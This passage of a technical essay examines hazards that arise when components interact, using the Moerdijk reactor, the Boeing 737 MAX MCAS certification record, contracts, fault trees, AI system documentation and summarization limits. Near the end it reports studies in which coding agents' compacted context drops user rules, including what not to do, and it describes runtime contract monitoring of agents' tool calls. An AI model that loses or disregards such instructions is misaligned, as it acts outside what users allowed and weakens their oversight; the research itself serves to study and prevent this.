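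The model also leaves out a lot even when the rules are right. Its capabilities are permanent, so once the flare connection closes, it stays closed, whereas at Moerdijk somebody could have reopened it. The model has no quantities, so it can't represent pressure that rises too fast for the relief devices. And because a rule can only require that something is present, every subset of a safe set is safe, so in the model, removing a relief valve from a safe plant can never make it dangerous. An analyst could add "no relief valve" as a separate capability, but fitting a valve would not remove that capability.

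More realistic models need components whose states change over time, which makes the models much harder to check. A system of ten components, each with ten states, has 10 billion joint states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents based on language models, found no general method for verifying arbitrary systems of several agents from their parts. It recommends contracts, which engineers already use to avoid searching all the joint states of other systems.

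### A contract between two components

An assume-guarantee contract for a component has two parts. The assumption A describes what the component needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee G describes what it will do if it gets that. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines both as sets of behaviours. A component M satisfies the contract if

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where ⟦M⟧ is everything M can do and Ā is every behaviour in which the assumption is false. So whenever the assumption holds, the guarantee must hold too. If the assumption is false, the component may do anything. One of the paper's examples is an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies valid authorization, and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorized limit.

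Here is a pair of contracts for a plant a bit like Moerdijk, with invented figures:

- **Reactor.** Assumes that the flare connection never stays closed for more than five minutes at a time. Guarantees that the pressure stays below the limit.
- **Flare protection.** Assumes nothing about the reactor. Guarantees that the connection closes when the liquid level is too high and stays closed until an operator resets it.

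To combine them, an engineer checks whether the flare protection's guarantee satisfies the reactor's assumption, and finds that it doesn't. If the operator takes half an hour to reset the connection, the flare protection still meets its guarantee, but the reactor's assumption is false, so its guarantee to keep the pressure down no longer applies. At Moerdijk the connection had been closed for about 32 minutes when the reactor burst. The engineer can find this conflict without knowing any chemistry or simulating the plant.

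Suppose the designers change the flare protection so that it reopens the connection as soon as the level drops. They also add an assumption that a pump will always bring the level down within three minutes. The connection now stays closed for at most three minutes, so the reactor's assumption holds. But someone must check that the pump's contract guarantees this, and the pump may depend on a power supply. The engineers have to trace each assumption back to something they have good reason to believe.

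Analysis by parts can go wrong if the components' assumptions form a circle. Suppose component 1 guarantees good output if component 2's output is good, and component 2 guarantees good output if component 1's is good. If both produce bad output, both assumptions are false, so both components have satisfied their contracts. One way to prevent this is to require that both outputs start good and that each stays good for one step longer than the other has. Then neither component can be the first to go wrong. Analysis by parts can therefore still work for systems with feedback, but the contracts have to deal with time explicitly.

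*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes contracts as a standard way to verify other systems whose parts run at the same time, but says that using them for language models, whose output varies from run to run, is an open challenge. ContrAgent, the system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, instead applies contracts to the sequence of tool calls an agent makes. During a run, it tracks whether an assumption has failed, the agent has broken a guarantee, or an obligation is still pending.

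Contracts can also contain false claims. Shell's engineers might well have signed the reactor's guarantee in good faith, since they thought a runaway reaction was impossible. The two contracts could then be fully compatible after the redesign, and the reactor could still burst.

### Fault trees from component annotations

Some other methods start with the ways components can fail. *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, by Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, describes one of the best developed, Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies (HiP-HOPS).

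An engineer starts with a model of how materials, energy and data pass between components. For each component, the engineer writes down how failures at its outputs depend on failures at its inputs and on faults inside it. A valve might give no flow because it is blocked, is stuck closed, or receives no control signal. These annotations don't name other components, so engineers can reuse them in other systems.

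HiP-HOPS then takes a failure of the whole system and works backwards along the connections, replacing each input failure with the annotation of the component that supplies that input. This produces a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would cause the system failure. The program then simplifies the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that would cause that failure.

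The aircraft batteries show how this could reveal something that isn't in any single annotation. In a simplified version:

- Smoke stays in the aircraft = battery malfunction AND smoke removal fails
- Smoke removal fails = valve stuck OR no power
- No power = power unit fault OR battery malfunction

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives: battery malfunction AND (valve stuck OR power unit fault OR battery malfunction). This simplifies to "battery malfunction", so that single failure is enough to cause an accident that seemed to need two separate ones. The program has in effect tested the independence assumption, using descriptions of the parts and how they connect.

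According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, HiP-HOPS can usually analyse models with thousands of possible failures in a few seconds. The Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation, a related method from the 1990s, needed a model separate from the design, and the two tended to become inconsistent. Its successor uses the design itself but must try failures one combination at a time, which takes too long when there are many combinations. State-event fault trees can represent changing states, but the number of states can grow exponentially. Other tools inject faults into a simulation of the whole system. They don't need hand-written annotations, but testing more than two failures together is usually impractical.

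An earlier version of HiP-HOPS could not handle systems that move between states. *Model-Based Functional Safety Analysis and Architecture Optimisation* reports that later work added a logic for sequences of faults. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues point out that safety analyses in the process industry have neglected the program that runs a plant's automatic protection system. They offer a way to analyse that program and combine the results with HiP-HOPS.

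These methods have more trouble with accidents in which nothing fails. The flare connection at Moerdijk closed as its designers intended. A fault tree can include normal events, so an engineer could have written "no way out for gas = connection stuck closed OR liquid level high", and HiP-HOPS would then have carried both causes through to the reactor. But an engineer who was asked only how the protection system could fail would have had no particular reason to include the liquid level.

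HiP-HOPS also follows only the connections in the model. Even if the rental company's engineers had annotated every part of their anti-theft device and connected it correctly to the engine, the battery and the ignition, the fault tree would not have included the ferry unless somebody had added a moving deck under the car to the model.

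## What component documents leave out

The methods in the last section can work out an interaction hazard from descriptions of the parts, but only if somebody has written down the facts they need. Often nobody has. People write component documents for a purpose, such as selling a part, getting it approved or telling operators how to run it, and they can't foresee everything the part will end up next to. Six kinds of information tend to go missing, and the accidents described so far include an example of each:

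- Assumptions about other components. The anti-theft device relied on the assumption that nobody but a thief moves a car while its engine is off.
- Behaviour outside normal operation. Shell tested its alternative catalyst with no ethylbenzene present, although ethylbenzene flows over the pellets during every restart.
- Timing. The restart instructions at Moerdijk left out the six hours of circulation that the pellets needed.
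- Shared resources. A test of the aircraft's smoke removal on its own would not show that a battery malfunction could cut off its power.
- Human responses. A complete description of the Tupolev's thrust reversers would not tell a reader that pilots might raise the engine power when the reversers stayed shut.
- Later changes. The catalyst supplier raised the share of chromium(VI) without breaking the agreed specification, so nobody had to revise it.

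The list is rough, and one omission can fit under several headings. All six kinds of omission played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which have an unusually full public record of who had written down what, and where.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the latest version of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous version, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. Their size and position made the pilots' control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in tight turns and close to a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

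Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function in the flight control computer. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. If a sensor registered a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the control column feel as heavy as the rules required.

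A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, grounded the 737 MAX and later published an account of what had gone wrong. The FAA (2020) describes a sequence like this:

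1. One sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack.
2. MCAS used only that sensor, and moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The pilots moved the stabilizer back with an electric switch and released the switch.
4. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later it acted again, because the reading was still high.
5. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was.

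If each command tilts the stabilizer by 2 degrees and the pilots undo 1.5 degrees, the stabilizer is 2 degrees out of place after four rounds. In the accidents, the error eventually became too large for the pilots to counter with the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that the control column moves.

Unlike in the ferry case, a component did fail here. An earlier repair had left the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft miscalibrated. But one bad sensor should not bring down an airliner, and the rest of the sequence came from how Boeing had designed the parts to work together.

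### How MCAS grew and the documents did not

After the second crash, the FAA asked a team from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how the flight control system was approved. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, which is partly why its engineers did not regard the function as new. Revision C of the software requirements contained only values for high speeds, as on the tanker. During the flight programme, Boeing found that the 737 MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

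The change widened the range of speeds and also required MCAS to move the stabilizer further at low speed, where, the FAA explains, control surfaces have less effect. But Boeing's system safety assessment stopped at Revision C. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case, so the low-speed values didn't need updating. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

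Other documents had gaps too, though much of the missing information existed elsewhere:

| Document or analysis | What it left out | Where else to find it |
|---|---|---|
| System safety assessment and certification plans | The extension of MCAS to low speeds | Revisions D and E of the software requirements |
| Functional hazard assessment, as sent to the FAA | The details of the analysis, including important assumptions | Boeing's internal coordination sheets |
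| Flight crew operating manual | How MCAS works | An earlier draft, until about the start of 2016 |
| Analysis of MCAS activating by mistake | The other cockpit effects of a faulty sensor | Work on sensor failures for earlier aircraft |
| All of the above | How ordinary crews would cope with everything at once | Nowhere that the review team could find |

The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and too late to influence the design. Many of the certification documents were revisions of documents about the 737 NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information reached disconnected groups in fragments. Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents it submitted.

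The rules also made the connection with the sensor easy to miss. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to examine each change and the areas that the change affects. The angle of attack sensors affected MCAS, but they were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them. The review team recommends that the FAA also require manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change". The FAA had asked about the cumulative effects of all the changes on pilot training, but Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to consider them, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016.

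### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing relied on the crew to deal with any false activation of MCAS. The time it allowed them came from FAA guidance for test flights. When test pilots try out a malfunction, they often allow one second for recognizing it and three more before they react. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond correctly within the same four seconds. Since MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, it would have moved it by

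4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome.

The review team found no studies to support those times. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it. An airline crew on an ordinary flight has neither advantage. Boeing also tested how the aircraft handled with the stabilizer out of position by using three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS could move the stabilizer faster.

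Boeing also assumed that the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each activation, and so concluded that several activations were no worse than one. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the preliminary accident reports suggest that neither crew responded as Boeing expected.

Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced 737 NG pilots. But Air Canada, for example, had never bought a 737 before the MAX, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

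A contract like those described in the last section would have stated such assumptions explicitly, but someone would still have had to check whether real pilots met them.

### What a reader of the full file could have found

Someone with every Boeing document could have made several of the missing connections. The simplest, which required no engineering, was that the safety assessment was out of date because it referred to Revision C and the aircraft had Revision E.

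With some knowledge of aircraft, the reader could also have traced the path from one sensor through MCAS to the stabilizer and noticed that nothing along it compared the two sensors or limited the total movement. The design also reset MCAS after each use of the switch. Together, these facts imply that a single bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The cockpit warnings and MCAS are linked less obviously, through the pilots' attention, which is a shared resource like the power supply in the battery example. Boeing carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor, and made separate ones about how they would respond to a false activation of MCAS. But a faulty sensor can cause both the warnings and a false activation, and the same two pilots then have to deal with them together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that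 adding MCAS had invalidated the older assumptions under some conditions, and that Boeing had not formally revalidated them.

A reader who knew the research on pilots would have had more reason to worry. The review cites a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows to recognize and respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them. Several older FAA studies of general aviation pilots recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. These studies predate the certification of the 737 MAX, so the linking rule that surprised pilots respond slowly was already available outside the file.

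No document showed how ordinary crews would respond to this combination of problems. Nobody had designed a human factors test for MCAS, and Boeing had not fully assessed the workload that a faulty sensor would cause with MCAS installed. A reader could have suspected that four seconds was too short, but finding out by how much would have required testing crews in a simulator.

Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have an alert that told the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Even a careful reader who relied on a description of the intended design would have assumed that crews would get this warning, when many might not.

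It is unclear whether anyone would have made these links before the accidents, since Boeing had the whole file and missed the hazard. The review team believes that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overwhelm the elevator. This is plausible, but the team made that judgment already knowing about the accidents. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing also had only 24 engineers for all of the company's programmes, so access to more documents might not have helped much.

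A later finding by Boeing and the FAA is better evidence, because it did not come from hindsight about the crashes. When they reviewed an integrated safety analysis of MCAS, they identified an extremely unlikely failure in the flight control computer that also required the pilots to react in time. Boeing then added a monitor that lets the two computers check each other. Examining the function as a whole therefore revealed a further hazard, but the work involved far more than reading documents. The FAA spent over 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests.

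The 2019 review team spent two weeks on Boeing's certification records. Export controls and the rules of the accident investigations restricted what it could see, so some of the analyses it could not find may exist.

### Documents about AI components

AI developers often describe a model in a document called a model card. A system card is usually a longer safety report on a model or a product built around one. Many products combine one company's model with software, data and tools from several others.

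*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee who is only momentarily stressed writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and an outside service uses these to classify the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report.

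To foresee this, a reader would have to know how the outside service treats messages about working late, and what the company does when the service detects a crisis. The language model's card would contain neither fact, because the model's developer may never have heard of the service or the company. Neumann and Singh point out that each organisation can generally see only the parts it manages. They also argue that most audits examine either the model alone or the finished product as a black box, and so overlook how the parts in between affect one another.

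The best figures on what developers disclose come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compiles public information on 30 prominent AI agents. The index has 45 fields for each agent, and about 83 percent of them are filled, but those entries average only 14 words. Gaps are most common in the fields on safety and social impact, where 135 of 240 are empty, and in those on how agents interact with websites, other software and other agents.

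Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) For agents without one, a buyer might have to rely on documents about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn of "false assurance from model-only documentation", because safety also depends on an agent's planning, memory and tools. Boeing made a similar mistake when it reused parts of the 737 NG's safety assessment for the MAX without enough scrutiny.

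Better documents from each developer would help, but they could not cover everything. Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, so customers can create combinations that the developer has never seen. Businesses also build their own agents on platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze. Neither HubSpot nor its customers could fully document a finished agent alone, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the platform and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

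These figures describe public information at the end of 2025, and developers have released many systems since. When a field is empty, the developer may still have the answer in an internal file, as Boeing did with its coordination sheets.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop large general-purpose models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that new criteria may explain part of the fall, although some drops were steep (Meta went from 60 to 31).

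Of the 100 indicators, those closest to covering interactions are whether a company discloses the agent protocols a model supports, the other models it derives from, and a log of its changes. A change log would address one of the six omissions, but none of the indicators appears to cover how a model behaves when connected to other components. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, but it seems that a company could score 100 without describing any interactions.

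Some researchers and governments want companies to list what their AI products contain. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, offer a classification to help organisations list everything their AI systems depend on. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues for an "AI bill of materials" that shows the models, datasets, software and services inside a product. It notes that the US cybersecurity agency supported the idea in 2023, as did the G7 countries' agencies in 2025 and 2026.

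A bill of materials would show which components might affect one another, which people need to know before they can look for interactions. It would not include the rules for how those components affect one another. For the workplace chatbot, it would list the database and the outside service, but probably not the fact that messages about late nights can turn ordinary stress into a crisis. Similarly, a parts list for the 737 MAX would have included the sensor and the flight control computer, but probably not the rules for how the computer responded to the sensor.

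### When a machine writes the explanations

A language model can write some of the missing documents. It might explain what a program does based on its source code, or describe how another AI model appears to reach its answers. These explanations can be wrong, and a single error can prevent readers from identifying a hazard that they could only infer by combining several documents.

Suppose that a hazard follows from three facts in three explanations, and that each fact is right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

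0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 percent. With ten facts it would be 35 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all three facts, a reader would need each to be right about 96.5 percent of the time. (The 90 percent is only an illustration. Real error rates will vary with the model and with what it has to explain.)

Errors may well not be independent, especially if the same model writes all the explanations. With three facts, this changes the result only moderately. All three are right 70 percent of the time if no two errors ever occur together, and 90 percent of the time if the errors always occur together. But errors that occur together are harder to notice, because the explanations agree with one another, as Shell's test programme and its study of dangerous reactions did about ethylbenzene.

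The calculation also assumes that each explanation includes the necessary fact. If a model mentions the fact 80 percent of the time and gets it right in 90 percent of those cases, the chance that an explanation states it correctly is 72 percent, and the chance that three independent facts are all stated correctly is 37 percent.

A factual error can also lead the reader to infer the opposite hazard. If a machine-written explanation of the two drug labels described the first drug as speeding up the enzyme instead of blocking it, a doctor who trusted the explanation might raise the dose of the second drug while it was already building up.

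Readers can catch errors by checking statements against the original code, label or test result. Someone who suspects a hazard that depends on three statements needs to check only those three. This works well against false alarms, but if an error has hidden a real hazard, the reader has no reason to suspect it or to check those three statements rather than any others.

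## What is lost when each document is summarized separately

Suppose that every component document is complete and correct. The people who make decisions about the system may still read only a summary of the whole set. If the set is too long for a language model to process at once, the usual solution is to summarize it in stages. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the common procedure:

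1. Split the text into pieces.
2. Have a language model summarize each piece on its own.
3. Join neighbouring summaries up to a length limit, and have the model summarize the result.
4. Repeat step 3 until only one summary is left.

When the input is a set of component documents, each document is the obvious piece. In step 2 the model works on each document without the others, and every later step depends on what the model kept from it. *ToM* (2025), which presents a tree-shaped variant of the procedure, warns that processing pieces independently may break essential connections between them.

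A hospital might have a backup program that locks the patient database for ten minutes at 2 a.m. every night. Its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, fetch their dose limits from the database at the same time and keep the old limits if they get no reply. A fair summary of the backup program's document might be "copies the patient database every night", and of the pumps' document, "updates its dose limits every night". A reader who checked each summary against its source would find little to object to. But without the times, nobody can work out that the pumps never receive new limits, so a limit that doctors lowered last week would still have no effect.

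The summarizer had no good reason to keep the time of the backup. Suppose each other component has a 1 in 100 chance of needing the database at that moment. The backup time is then almost certainly irrelevant to any given component. But if the hospital has 200 other components and the chances are independent, the probability that it matters to at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

The summaries must also keep both times. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to shorten every document in a collection by 85 percent. If such summaries kept 15 percent of the facts at random, two particular facts would both survive only about 2 percent of the time. In practice, summarizers keep what seems important within a document, which could make the odds better or worse. The developers checked that the system could still find the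 right document after the shortening, but a search can succeed even when the summary has lost the time of a backup.

### How much one document can reveal

Information theory gives exact figures, in bits, for simple cases. A bit is the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In one simple case, two components each have a setting of 0 or 1, each chosen as if by a separate toss of a fair coin. Each component's document gives only its own setting.

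Suppose two programs exchange temperatures, and each has its own document saying whether it uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. The hazard occurs when the settings differ, because one program then misreads the other's figures. An analyst who has read neither document puts the chance of this at one half, and still does after learning that one program uses Fahrenheit. Either document alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about the hazard, while the two together provide 1 bit, which is enough to determine whether it is present.

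The drug labels from earlier are different, because the hazard occurs only when both settings are 1: one drug blocks enzyme E, and the other needs E to leave the body. The chance of this is one quarter, so the analyst's uncertainty at the start is

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.811 bits.

Half the time, the label the analyst reads contains a 0, which rules out the hazard and leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time it contains a 1, which raises the chance of the hazard to one half and leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so one label provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the hazard. Both labels together provide all 0.811 bits.

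Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, offer a way to divide up such totals, called partial information decomposition. Some of the information may come from only one source (unique), and some from either source (redundant). The rest is synergy, which is available only to someone who has both sources. With two sources, the four parts add up to the total:

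total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergy.

In the temperature example, the whole bit is synergy. For the drug labels, researchers disagree about the amount of synergy. Williams and Beer measure redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each outcome, then averaging across outcomes. The two labels provide equal amounts, so all 0.311 bits count as redundant and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) objects that two independent settings can't contain overlapping information, so it puts the redundancy at zero and the synergy at 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

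| The hazard occurs when | One document | Both documents | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one setting is 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both settings are 1 | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.189 or 0.5 bits, depending on the measure |

*Multivariate information measures* (2011) compares several older measures on the same two cases and likewise finds that they agree on one and disagree on the other. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also finds Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy unsatisfactory and proposes a replacement. A review of the competing measures, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, came out as recently as 2026. The dispute changes little for readers of component documents, since the synergy is above zero on either measure.

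The two rows differ in whether one document alone can contain a sign of danger. When the hazard needs both settings to be 1, a summarizer can find such a sign, because a 1 in either document makes the hazard more likely. Most of the hazards described so far are like this. At Moerdijk, for example, the gas and the closed flare connection were both necessary. When the hazard comes from a mismatch, such as Celsius in one document and Fahrenheit in the other, neither unit is a warning sign by itself.

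A detail can raise the chance of a hazard and still leave it unlikely. If each of the two preconditions has a 1 in 100 chance of being present, instead of 1 in 2, finding one raises the chance of the hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A summarizer who kept every such detail would keep 99 that were not part of a hazard for each one that was.

### The shortest summary that never misses a shared resource

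Many interaction hazards begin with two components that use the same resource, such as a database, a power supply or an enzyme. Suppose a system has n such resources, and someone summarizes one component without knowing what else the system will contain. A reader later gets this summary and the full list of resources that another component uses, and has to decide whether the two components share any. How long must the summary be for the reader always to be right?

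It needs n bits in the worst case. Roughgarden gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), where this is the disjointness problem:

1. A component either uses a resource or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of resources.
2. A summary of n − 1 bits can take only 2ⁿ⁻¹ forms. (Even if shorter summaries count too, there are only 2ⁿ − 1 forms.)
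3. There are more sets than forms, so at least two different sets, A and B, have the same summary.
4. Since A and B differ, some resource r is in one of them and not in the other. Say it is in A.
5. Let the other component use r and nothing else. It shares a resource with a component that uses A, but not with a component that uses B.
6. The reader sees the same summary in both cases and so gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

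A summary of n bits is enough, because it can record a yes or no for every resource. Roughgarden also proves that the necessary length grows in proportion to n even if the reader only has to be right with probability two thirds.

A summary must hold more information when it is written before anyone knows what the other component is. If the writer knew, one bit would be enough to record whether the two share a resource. One bit would also be enough in the temperature example, as long as the writer knew that units mattered.

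This suggests giving the summarizer the question first. *SPD-RAG* (2026) assigns one agent to each document, gives it the question, and then merges the agents' findings in stages. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* considers summarizing each document only after a user has asked something, but notes that this slows the system down because the model must do extra work for every question. Interaction hazards could require much more work. In a set of 1,000 documents, the summarizer would have to read each document with the 999 others in mind just to cover hazards that involve two components.

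An n-bit summary is short. With 10,000 resources, it takes up 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. Most components use only a few resources, so listing those resources by number takes even less space. Each number from 1 to 10,000 fits into 14 bits, so a component that uses 20 resources needs a list of 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes an even better method for small sets, found by Håstad and Wigderson. If each side has k resources and a small chance of error is acceptable, a number of bits proportional to k is enough, however large n is. But the two sides have to take turns sending messages, so the method can't be used with summaries that are already finished.

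A prose summary misses shared resources because its writer uses the space for what seems important in the document, not because the space is too short. A 1,000-word summary takes up about 6,000 bytes, which could hold the whole 10,000-bit record several times. The remedy is to attach an interface list to every summary, with an entry for everything through which the component can affect others or be affected by them. Whoever merges the summaries should copy these lists in full so that a computer can compare every list with every other.

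An interface list must use the same names in every document, or the comparison will miss matches. Like a bill of materials, it also doesn't show whether a connection is dangerous. Recording whether a component ignores, reads, changes, or both reads and changes each resource takes two bits per resource instead of one, or 2,500 bytes for 10,000 resources. Even then, the list wouldn't show that the pumps need the database at 2 a.m. unless "the database at 2 a.m." were an entry. The hardest limit to overcome is that someone has to choose the n resources. For example, a list for the 737 MAX would have had to include the pilots' attention.

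In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) apply this mathematics to AI agents. When the record of an agent's work becomes too long for its language model, context compaction replaces the record with something shorter, usually a summary, and the agent continues from there. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest record that can answer a given range of later questions is exactly as long as the shortest one-way message in the corresponding communication problem, at the same error rate. They also prove that for some questions, keeping selected pieces of the record takes more space than writing a new text.

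They then gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later use would be to check whether particular items were in the set. After compaction, the answers were about as good as random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, which is a compact table of bits that never misses an item in the set but sometimes wrongly reports one that isn't, did far better. A control experiment showed that the information had been lost during compaction. Hardly anyone would ask for a prose summary of 15,000 arbitrary items, so the result doesn't show that the service is bad at its normal work. But a complete record of which resources a component uses is rather like such a set, and a short program can store it reliably. Much the same limits apply to groups of language models that each hold part of the facts and exchange short messages.

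### Whether summarizers combine their sources

A summarizer that has all the documents at once doesn't face this bound, but it still has to combine them. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models did so, using critics' reviews of about 9,000 films and about 2,600 medical reviews that each pooled the results of several clinical trials. A good summary should reflect how favourable the critics were overall, or whether the trials together showed that a treatment had an effect.

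The tone of film summaries by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of favourable reviews, compared with 0.84 for summaries by people. When DeYoung and colleagues deleted some of the favourable or unfavourable reviews, so that a correct summary would have a different tone, the correlation for GPT-4 fell to 0.68. The tone of most models' summaries changed too little. It also changed when the same reviews came in a different order, though less for GPT-4 than for most.

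DeYoung and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the models had memorized the original verdicts during training. If so, a model could seem to combine its sources while actually recalling the answer. When the researchers were preparing the experiment and simply asked GPT-4 to summarize the reviews, it summarized each one separately. They had to change the instructions several times to get an overall verdict.

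Polzak and Lozano (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether 24 models could reach the same conclusions as medical experts when given the same studies. Larger models were not consistently better, and performance tended to fall as the texts got longer. Unlike the experts, none of the models was sceptical of findings from weak studies.

In both experiments, each source was roughly a vote on the same question. The task was to weigh the votes, and nobody had to connect a fact in one document with a different fact in another. *Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization* (Walden, Kuchmiichuk and colleagues, 2024) came closer to requiring such connections. Its summaries describe one event using a short Wikipedia passage and the longer article that it cites. GPT-4o scored 69.6 out of 100 for recovering details such as who did what and where when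 it summarized the passage alone, and 42.7 when it had to use both texts. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the combined summaries contain more details and the cited articles are long. The model was also told which event to describe, an advantage that someone searching for an unknown hazard doesn't have.

### Newer tests of summarizing in stages

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, compared summarizing in stages with other methods on collections of about 100 documents. One of the researchers rated 62 sets of summaries without knowing which method had produced each summary. The staged summaries were worst or tied for worst in 44 sets. Selecting the most relevant documents and then summarizing them together worked best.

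Some intermediate summaries contained much more of the important information than the final one, because the model dropped it while merging. Staged summaries became more abstract at each level and often omitted names and numbers. In the hospital example, the hazard depends on such a number. Apart from a brief trial with Gemini 1.5, which showed similar trends, the test used fairly small open models, so newer models may well lose less.

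Merging can also add errors. Ou and Lapata point out that repeated merging can amplify statements that a model has made up, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording and fact accumulate when a model repeatedly reworks its own output. Ou and Lapata got more faithful summaries by giving the model passages from the original text at each merge. The best version combined the summaries with sentences that a separate program had picked out as the most important in each piece. This should help with accuracy, but it probably wouldn't rescue the time of the backup, which isn't among the most important sentences of its own document. (Some metrics for faithfulness also penalize content that the source doesn't state, so they could mark down a summary for a correct inference.)

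Knowing the question doesn't always help. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 817 questions about documents of 100 pages or more, using images of the pages. The model scored 0.204 when it had the whole document and 0.193 when it answered from pieces of up to 100 pages and then merged the answers. It had scored 0.444 on documents of under 100 pages. The merging step could not recover evidence that the model had not found in any piece.

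The most relevant recent results come from agents that have to continue from their own summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

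In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, and about what not to do, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet more frequent compaction hardly affected the scores of the two newer models. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see its progress, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the user's message once the summary omits it. A test that measured only whether the agent finished its task would therefore not detect this loss.

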